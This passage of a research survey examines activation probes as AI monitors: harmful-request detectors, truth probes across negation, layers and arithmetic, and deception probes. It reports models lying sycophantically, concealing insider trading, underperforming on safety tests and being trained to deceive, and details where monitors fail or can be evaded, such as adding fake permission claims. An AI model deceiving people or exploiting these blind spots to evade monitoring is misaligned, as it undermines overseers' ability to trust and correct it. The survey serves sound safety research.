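Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to remove such clues from a far larger collection of about 520,000 pairs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote requests from public collections of harmful prompts as a person might type them, then wrote a harmless version of each that kept as many of the words as possible. One pair consists of a question about which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes at home and the same question about stage money.

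A program counted words that kept appearing in one type of request, harmful or harmless, so that later pairs could use them in the other type. Some words still gave clues about which request was harmful. The word "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, while "own" appeared only in the harmless request in 14,815 more pairs than only in the harmful one. Further editing reduced these differences to 7,377 and 5,988 pairs.

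Wu and Wei trained probes on this collection and five others made of similarly close pairs. In each case, the error that remained with plentiful labels fell steadily with the size of the model:

1 − AUROC = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters, and A and α depend on the task and the family of models. The number of labels matters too. Their fitted formula implies that a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1,300 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error when telling true statements from false ones. Schwarz's matched-label classifiers reached at least 0.98 after training on about 112 requests. The tasks and probes differ, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect such fast learning if the 70 pairs contain easy clues.

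On balance, the evidence suggests that the main problems are the broad training contrast and the threshold derived from it. The activations contain information about the requested act, but these experiments don't show how accurately a probe could read it when the vocabulary no longer reveals the label.

### Two very different false-alarm rates on XSTest

The probes that flagged nearly every legitimate request in Schwarz's pairs flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, whereas the probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of the same prompts. The two experiments differ in almost every design choice.

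| | Schwarz | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | chosen for each model, a third to three quarters of the way up | final |
| Tokens read | maximum over the first 64 | last |
| Harmful training data | 100 AdvBench prompts | one of several collections, up to 500 prompts |
| Harmless training data | 100 Alpaca prompts | Alpaca or Dolly, up to 500 prompts |
| Classifier | difference of averages | support vector machine |
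| Threshold | catches about 95% of AdvBench prompts held back from training | the classifier's own boundary |
| False alarms on XSTest | 0% to 1.2% | 40% to 80% |

The threshold is the most likely explanation. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, whereas Schwarz's threshold sits at the lower edge of the harmful scores. Suppose that AdvBench prompts average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, Alpaca prompts score near 0, and XSTest's harmless prompts score about 6. A boundary at 5 flags all the XSTest prompts. A threshold of about 8.4 catches 95% of the AdvBench prompts and flags none of the XSTest prompts.

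The type of classifier probably matters less. Schwarz's three alternative classifiers, which included a support vector machine, used the same activations and threshold rule, and none flagged any XSTest prompts. The layer is also unlikely to be the main cause. Wang and colleagues applied probes trained on one harmful collection to AdvBench, using the first, middle and final layers. The probes missed more than half of the prompts at all three layers. However, that test measured misses on AdvBench rather than false alarms on XSTest.

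Results from other probes also depend heavily on the threshold. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest and applied them to the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, another collection for testing excessive refusals. They caught 59% to 81% with the default threshold, but only 19% to 34% with a threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Schwarz also reports a monitor that reads activations while the model writes its answer and uses a fixed threshold of zero. It flagged 63% to 70% of XSTest's harmless prompts, though it also differs from the main probe in other ways.

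None of these experiments varied only the threshold on XSTest, so the reading position and the training data may also contribute. Wang and colleagues' probes read the last token, which in a question is often the question mark, whereas Schwarz removed final punctuation before computing activations. Wang and colleagues' probes were also trained on various collections of harmful requests, some consisting of questions like XSTest's.

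Schwarz's low rate is weak evidence that the probes understand XSTest's harmless prompts. Under the same threshold rule, the text-only classifiers flagged only 0.8% and 4.8% of them, although counting words can hardly reveal that killing a Python process is harmless. XSTest's short questions may just look different from AdvBench's commands. Both experiments also left out XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. A probe that passes nearly all the harmless questions because of their form would also pass many of the unsafe ones.

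### Kinds of harm absent from training

A developer cannot collect examples of every kind of harm in advance. A probe that has learned to recognise dangerous topics will tend to miss harmful requests on topics missing from its training data, while one that has learned to recognise harmful acts should work on those topics too.

Researchers have mostly trained a separate probe for each kind of harm. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) built 55 probes, one for each subcategory in a collection of harmful questions, and report high accuracy. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca, keeping a tenth of the data for testing. Such a probe can succeed by recognising its topic, and its accuracy on one subcategory doesn't show that it would detect another. Wu and Wei likewise assume that each new area of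 harm requires a new probe. Their test set for harmful requests holds back pairs but not whole categories, so it doesn't measure transfer between categories either.

Tsatsos came closer by dividing XSTest into eight groups, training on seven and testing on the eighth. The average AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four models. Two of the groups, discrimination and privacy, are kinds of harm, but most of the others are ways of sounding harmful, such as figures of speech or words with two meanings. So the result shows transfer between forms of ambiguity more than between harms. The same kind of probe reached only 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, which was written by other people using a different method.

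In *False Sense of Security*, probes caught between 0% and 43% of the examples in two unfamiliar harmful collections. These collections contained both new kinds of harm and new formats, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the failures.

Řeháček and colleagues evaluated their urgency probes only on topics they had not used to fit them. The probes agreed with oncologists at 0.65 and 0.81, while two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.96 on the same queries. This suggests that a direction built from topic-matched pairs can transfer to new topics, at least for the urgency of medical queries. Testing whether this also holds for harmful requests would take a similar experiment, with one category of harm left out of training and legitimate requests included for every category.

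### Facts that are not in the prompt

A monitor gives identical requests identical scores, so better training cannot help when the correct label depends on something the user has not written. Suppose 100 users send the same request for help modifying a malware sample. 70 of them work for a team with permission to test it, and the other 30 are attackers. The monitor must either block all 70 legitimate users or miss all 30 attackers. AUROC on these requests is exactly 0.5 for any model, layer or training set.

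Authorisation is one of several such facts that Schwarz lists, along with who owns the system, the user's role and where the material came from. The matched pairs avoid the problem by counting authorisation only when the request mentions it, so the high AUROCs after matched training show only that a probe can respond to what a request states.

Anyone can claim to have permission. A probe trained on pairs in which the legitimate requests mention an authorised investigation may learn to lower its score for those words, and an attacker could then add them to a harmful request. The policy determines whether a claim of permission should change the label. If the policy requires proof, an unverified claim is nuisance variation and the monitor should ignore it.

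A system can, however, supply verified facts itself. In one of Wu and Wei's collections, the two examples in each pair contain the same content but different policy clauses, only one of which the content violates. A probe that judged only how harmful the content was could not separate the two. Probes on larger models made fewer errors in telling them apart, so a probe can use a relevant fact added to the input. An operator could add a user's confirmed role in a part of the prompt that the user cannot edit, though neither Wu and Wei nor Schwarz tested this. Schwarz instead suggests checking authorisation outside the probe, with human review for unclear cases, and argues that a high score alone should not override verified permission.

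## Truth probes across negation, task and difficulty

A monitor for falsehoods should apply the same standard to statements about geography and chemistry, but its output should flip when "not" is added to a statement. Researchers study both requirements with truth probes, which they fit to a model's activations on statements labelled true or false. The activations usually come from the final token, often the full stop.

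The labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it or whether the model's own answers are correct. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, its answer is incorrect but honest. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in calling an answer a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one.

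Truth and belief are hard to tell apart on the data researchers use. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their datasets from statements that a model is very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." On such statements, a probe for truth would give the same answers as a probe for what the model believes, or for what most people believe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that accurate predictions are not enough to show belief. In their analogy, someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can forecast them well by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

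In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs had been verified from their written reasoning. The detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Transfer across topics and failure on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann applied an apparently successful method to LLaMA 30B, training probes on statements about several topics and testing them on a topic left out of training. The probes classified general scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, but negated versions of such facts with only 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had found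 a property that merely coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation.

Marks and Tegmark reached a more hopeful conclusion later that year. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording can label the same number comparisons with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high score on those alone is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. But those wording cues should help little with Spanish vocabulary, so the transfer is much better evidence.

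Marks and Tegmark also suggested that negation causes trouble because a model may represent how closely two things, such as Beijing and China, are associated. This association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Similarly, the probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to text have a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements placing cities in countries and −0.63 for the negated versions.

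Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements always lie on the same side. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true and false statements swap sides when the statement is negated. By estimating both directions, Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger conceded that t_G could still be a combination of other features, which might come apart on new kinds of text.

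### Why the answers reverse

An example with invented numbers shows how a probe trained on affirmative statements goes wrong. Each activation has two coordinates, the first along t_G and the second along t_P. The polarity-dependent part is twice as large as the general part in the early layer and half as large in the later layer. Subtracting the average activation for false affirmative statements from the average for true ones therefore gives a direction proportional to (1, 2) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the later layer. The threshold is 0 in both layers.

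| Statement | Correct label | Early activation | Early score | Later activation | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

Both probes classify the affirmative statements perfectly. The early probe gets every negated statement wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0. It is too invariant because it largely ignores an edit that changes the label, giving positive scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

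For a difference-of-averages probe, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe's answers are therefore correct when the general part, t_G, is larger than the polarity-dependent part, t_P, and reversed when it is smaller. If the two are equal, the averages coincide and the probe does no better than chance. Even an AUROC of 0 means that the activations separate the classes, but flipping the probe's sign would make it fail on affirmative statements instead.

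Fitting the probe to both affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which gives the right answers at either layer. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The sum of the affirmative and negated directions had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

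The same fix works in a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a general truth direction fitted on Qwen3-32B that perfectly separated true from false among both affirmative and negated statements. In 15 adapted versions of the model, the unchanged direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new statements, but its median detection rate was only 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Reading every layer

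Most of these studies read one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four models, two from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks, which differ in how many steps it takes to judge a statement. (The label F1 below has nothing to do with the F1 score.)

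| Task | What judging it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Paris is in France. |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
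| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | one calculation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two calculations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three calculations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

For each task and layer, Poulis and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to the final-token activations of 70% of the examples. They tested each probe on the remaining examples and on the other eight tasks. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

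Probes for simple facts were almost perfect on new simple facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. A developer who tested only affirmative statements would see no difference between layer 7 and layer 16, even though the layer 7 probe ranks nearly all false negated statements above true ones.

The two directions of Bürger and colleagues account for the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture captures a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth, since Bürger and colleagues had read layer 12. Marks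 and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, but a probe that only detected "not" would give every negated statement the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a signal that tracks the facts and ignores the negation, which fits Marks and Tegmark's idea of association. Negation also remains detectable later on. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers of current models identified with perfect accuracy whether a sentence was negated.

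Layer depth cannot explain every failure on negation. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, and their probes still did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. Their model was older, and their probes were multilayer neural networks, which may have overfitted to the training topics. Probes that read a late layer therefore still need to be tested on negated statements.

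### Counting and arithmetic

Truth probes need later layers for harder tasks. Probes for the first four factual tasks became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and the longer counts improved in much later layers. At layer 12, where simple facts were already easy to classify, the probe for a single calculation had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

Truth probes are most clearly limited when the model has to count. A probe trained on a counting task had an AUROC of about 1.0 when the list contained two cities and about 0.8 when it contained three, with little further change at four or five. Two cities may be easy because the model can check each one separately, as it would for two facts joined by "and", while three seem to require an actual count.

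Transfer is affected more. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, close to chance, whereas one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain information about whether the longer counts are correct, but not along the direction that works for simpler statements. A rough estimate of quantity might be enough to produce the 0.82. For example, activations that represent only that few of the five cities are German could be enough to rule out "exactly 5" but not to distinguish 2 from 3.

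The arithmetic examples are harder to judge by rough estimate, because each false answer is within 10 of the correct one. Probes trained on problems with one calculation did well on new problems of the same kind, worse on problems with two calculations, and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-calculation problems had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-calculation problems. Transfer from arithmetic to geography was better, at least from the easiest calculations. At layer 25, the one-calculation probe averaged 0.96 on the three factual tasks that require no counting. Arithmetic and geography can therefore share a direction when both are easy for the model.

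Harder statements in these tasks are also longer, so difficulty is not the only thing that changes. Poulis and colleagues did not record how often the models could judge the statements correctly, so a fall in AUROC could come from the model failing to work out the answer or from a linear probe failing to read it.

### Asking the model for a verdict

In the experiments so far, the model only reads the statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the activation at the end. For simple, negated and paired facts, the probe directions were nearly at right angles to those found without the instruction. Differently worded requests for a verdict gave very similar directions.

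A probe fitted without the instruction can therefore fail when the instruction is present. AUROC dropped sharply at some layers on simple and negated facts, and was consistently lower on the counting tasks. It fell less for arithmetic probes.

Including the instruction in both training and testing improved some kinds of transfer. With an instruction, probes trained on two calculations averaged 0.96 on the factual tasks that did not involve counting, to which they had transferred only weakly before. A nonsense phrase or a request to read the sentence also changed the directions, though less, and did not bring the same improvement in transfer. The question had little effect on the directions without "Answer" at the end, so the effect apparently depends on the model being about to give a verdict. This agrees with David and Fomin's finding that appending a request to classify a message helps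 a probe for malicious prompts.

Even with the instruction, difficulty still limited the probes. Probes trained on simple facts still transferred poorly to the longer counts in all four models, and a probe trained and tested on three calculations had an AUROC of only 0.59 under one of the instructions. The probes that became better at judging facts were mainly the arithmetic probes in the Llama models and the counting probes in the Gemma models.

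### Stronger models, logic and question answering

Another possible reason for the trouble with negation, according to Bao and colleagues, is that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-trained version. Four types of probe gave similar results in the stronger models, so the choice of probe seems to matter less than the model.

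"Success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5, which is far too low for a monitor. Bao and colleagues also read only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they read layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. One would expect a mixture of successes and failures at such a layer, and a later layer might have given six successes. Bao and colleagues' results therefore can't be used to separate the effect of a more capable model from the effect of reading each model at a different stage of its processing.

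Probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder on three topics. They also transferred to question answering, including exam questions (MMLU) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). On MMLU, they outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting incorrect worked examples in the prompt hardly affected them, so their output depended on the final answer rather than the text before it.

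In a practical test, Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions and kept those that the probe classified as true. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were correct. The probe kept 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were correct. Based on these figures, the same probe used as a monitor for wrong answers would catch about 35% of them and falsely flag about 7% of the correct ones.

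Other studies conflict on how much different tasks have in common. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data transferred almost as badly, which suggests that the problem was the narrow training data rather than the probe's simplicity. Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. A probe trained on most of them was about 70% accurate on tasks held back from training, even with an average of only ten examples per dataset.

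By contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025) found that training on mixtures of tasks did not solve the problem. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise reports that the directions for correct answers on three benchmarks were nearly at right angles to each other in five models, with most cosines between −0.17 and 0.17.

Training on a mix of tasks could still help if their directions overlapped slightly, though not if the overlap were zero. Suppose that the directions for any two tasks have a cosine of 0.17, that a probe is 82% accurate on its own task, and that scores spread equally in every direction. A probe trained on one task would then be about 56% accurate on another. The average of 41 such directions would have a cosine of 0.39 with the direction for a new task and would be about 64% accurate on it. Both 56% and 64% would be too low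 for a monitor, so a developer who needs to check several kinds of answer should expect to fit and test a separate probe for each.

### Results the model has not computed

The changes a simple probe can ignore depend on the layer it reads. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for simple facts can ignore which city a statement mentions, but it cannot handle negation unless its training data includes negated statements. By the middle layers it can do both, and arithmetic requires even later layers. Choosing the layer by accuracy on the easiest data, or by how far apart the classes lie on one task, can therefore produce a monitor that fails on harder data or other tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that choosing layers by class separation gave different layers for different tasks.

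If the model never works out the answer, choosing a different layer won't help. A monitor can report an error in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 14" only if the model's activations encode that the result should be 13. A sufficiently complex probe might do the arithmetic itself from the numbers in the activations, but its output would then not show what the model had computed.

When a probe reads the activations matters for the same reason. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) cites evidence that probes at the last token rarely detect intermediate reasoning steps that a model has not written out, and that models compute partial answers as they write. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier probes that read the activations just after a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Those probes did better than chance on trivia but did worse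 on mathematics. A monitor for calculation errors may therefore work better after the model has written out its reasoning than at the end of the question.

Missing knowledge limits a probe in much the same way. Vicidomini's probes had an AUROC of 0.989 on facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reliably complete. The AUROC was 0.854 on a harder set, of which the model completed only 32% correctly.

A probe may also score low when the model has the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. As with requests in low-resource languages, scoring the probe separately on the statements that the model judges correctly helps to show whether the probe or the model is at fault. If the probe fails only where the model does, the developer needs a stronger model or an outside check,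 such as a calculator.

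## Truth probes across kinds of lie

A model that misremembers a date and a model that lies about it can write the same sentence. A falsehood monitor should flag both, but a deception monitor should flag only the lie, so the deception monitor's correct output depends on what the model believes as well as what it writes.

### Mistakes, lies and performances

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains monitors to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning anything a model asserts while believing it to be false. Such an assertion can be true if the model's belief is mistaken. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it doesn't cover a true statement chosen to mislead.

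| Example | Does the model believe it is false? | Is the user misled? | Should a deception monitor fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misremembers the date of a treaty | no | yes | no |
| The model denies inventing a citation that it invented | yes | yes | yes |
| A villain lies in a story the user asked for | yes | no | no |
| Playing a press officer, the model gives a customer a false reason for a recall | unclear | yes | under most policies |

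A model acting as a press officer is the difficult case. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that the model may represent itself as playing a character who would deny something, or may even hold different beliefs while playing the part. A policy meant to protect customers would still require an alarm, but a probe for the model's beliefs might have nothing to detect.

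It is hard to label whether a model is lying. A transcript can be enough when it contains a fact that the model contradicts, such as a search result. Otherwise researchers have to find out what the model believes, usually by asking the same question without any pressure to lie. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check labels obtained this way, about 25% of them changed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers still lack the confidently labelled examples needed for a proper evaluation.

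### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured how well probes transfer between kinds of truth and lie in Llama-3.3-70B. Five of their datasets contain true and false claims of different types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They trained the probes with logistic regression on layer 33 activations, averaged over the model's reply.

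The sixth dataset covers sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked science and mathematics exam questions, then repeated them with an introduction from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest example, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lie from the honest reply.

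For the seventh dataset, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed this with true or false statements. They labelled the false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and the true statements as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five types of truth also transferred well to each other, reaching 0.99 when trained on definitional claims and tested on empirical ones. But they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one.

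The two failures have different implications for a monitor. In the expectation-inverted data, the label is always the opposite of the statement's truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0. An AUROC near 0.55 means the probe tracked neither truth nor the user's request, so the instruction to play a dishonest person largely disabled it. But few policies would require an alarm when a model told to lie makes a true statement, and it isn't a knowing falsehood.

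Sycophancy is a more realistic concern, though its labels are also open to doubt. The model gave way in only 8.5% of cases, mostly when it had been unsure of its first answer. If the model had actually changed its mind, a truth probe should not fire. Ying and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only cases in which the model had been fairly confident. They got similar results when they kept only cases in which its first answer had been correct. Hopkins and colleagues' judges often ruled that sycophantic answers were not lies.

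### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

Training a probe on one kind of lie does not favor a direction that also detects other kinds. Suppose that factual lies raise the first coordinate of an activation by 3, sycophantic lies raise the second by 3, and a third kind raises the third. Each coordinate otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 1.

| Probe direction | Factual lies | Sycophantic lies | Third kind |
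|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), trained on factual lies | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1, 0), trained on sycophantic lies | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 0), trained on both | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The first two probes fail completely on each other's data, but a single direction detects both kinds of lie with an AUROC of 0.93. Their failure to transfer therefore shows only that their original training data was not enough to identify a general direction.

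The joint probe in this example adds two unrelated signals, so its success doesn't show that the model has one shared concept of lying. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may also be sums of more specific ones. A sum is good enough for a developer on the kinds of lie in the training set, but it may entirely miss kinds that weren't in it.

### Comparing probes by their scores

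The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions gives equal weight to every dimension, whereas most of the variation in Ying and colleagues' data lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192. They instead weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A is the probe from the original domain and w_B is a probe fitted on the target domain. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so this formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data.

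The two cosines can have opposite signs. If w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3), the ordinary cosine is −0.8. If the two coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1, the first coordinate dominates both scores and the weighted cosine is 0.83.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close fit is expected because the target domain's own probe ranks its examples almost perfectly. Its scores are therefore a good substitute for the labels, and any other probe whose scores correlate with them will also rank the examples well.

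For the same reason, the formula cannot replace labels. Finding w_B takes labelled examples from the target domain, which a developer could use to measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The formula is more useful for interpreting earlier results. Nearly perpendicular truth directions, like those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, are weak evidence that probes will not transfer, because many of the definitional, empirical and other probes that transferred well also had ordinary cosines near zero.

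### Removing one kind of truth at a time

Ying and colleagues used concept erasure to look for directions of different generality. Erasure removes whatever a linear probe can use to predict a label. In the simplest version, one fits a probe, rescales its direction to a vector v of length one, and subtracts that part of every activation:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

One then fits a new probe to what remains and repeats the process. Ying and colleagues did this first with probes trained on all the domains, then on groups of domains, and finally on single domains. The first general direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After they removed the shared directions, new probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on most others.

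They also used a method called LEACE to erase information about one type of truth at a time. Probes retrained on the other types still worked perfectly on their own data but transferred to only some of the remaining types, which suggests that some directions are shared by several types of truth but not all.

Erasure shows where a linear probe can find a distinction, but not what the distinction is about. A language model wrote most of the true claims and their false counterparts, so some domain-specific directions may reflect how the model phrased that type of falsehood.

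### Sycophancy after post-training

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant, seems to separate sycophancy from other falsehoods. In the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the four types of truth other than ethical truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. In two Qwen models, the same drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues put a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the result depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

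Ying and colleagues propose that this shift explains why chat models are more sycophantic than the models they come from, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. A developer who wants a monitor to catch sycophantic lies needs examples of them, since even 0.74 is too low.

### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took a different approach, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows as its reply in both cases. A logistic regression probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the activations during the reply. It skips the reply's last five tokens so that it can't simply learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

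Apollo tested its probe on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests, and reported AUROCs of at least 0.96. The detection rates it reported are less reliable than the AUROCs. Cooney found that Apollo's code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor averages scores over a whole response. With the threshold set correctly for 1% false alarms, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

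Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. AUROC ranged from 0.984, in a game where the model had to convince someone of a lie, to 0.374, on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. Across 2,000 variants of the probe, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%.

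Instructions written for particular kinds of deception helped only partly. The average AUROC rose from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.721 with the best single alternative. It reached 0.797 when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, which overstates what a developer could achieve by choosing in advance. On synthetic data for 16 known types of deception, the probe designed for a given type was among the best three for eight of the types, compared with three expected by chance.

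The original probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In one test the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. A probe trained to recognise instructions to deceive could understandably make this mistake, because the situation encouraged lying. A deception monitor has to distinguish lies from truthful answers given under the same pressure, so its training data needs both.

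### What an AUROC below chance means

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a result like the AUROC of 0.374 can arise even when the model has not hidden or lost the truth. In the paper's task, a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one.

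A Gemma model trained with rewards to deceive rivals every time told them the opposite of the true bit. In those conversations, a probe trained on conversations with allies ranked the true bit with an AUROC of 0.006, which means it was almost always backwards. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, so the true bit could still be read from the model's activations.

Jayabahu does not claim this explains the failures in other studies. The game states the secret bit in the prompt, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. That probe was also trained on about twice as many examples. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to include both truthful and deceptive situations when training a truth probe.

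### Scripted responses or the model's own

Apollo's training statements are scripted, meaning that researchers supply them instead of having the model generate its own. Scripted data is easy to produce and reuse, but a model may represent a lie differently when it chooses to tell it. The evidence is mixed on whether training on a model's own lies solves this problem.

Cooney compared Apollo's method with a probe trained on the model's own responses. That probe reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" On a collection of prompted lies, the two performed similarly. On Cooney's 13 models fine-tuned to deny hidden beliefs, such as one about the user's gender, both had a median AUROC of 0.75, but the probe trained on the model's own responses classified responses better at its threshold. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training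 data's source, because only that probe used the follow-up question.

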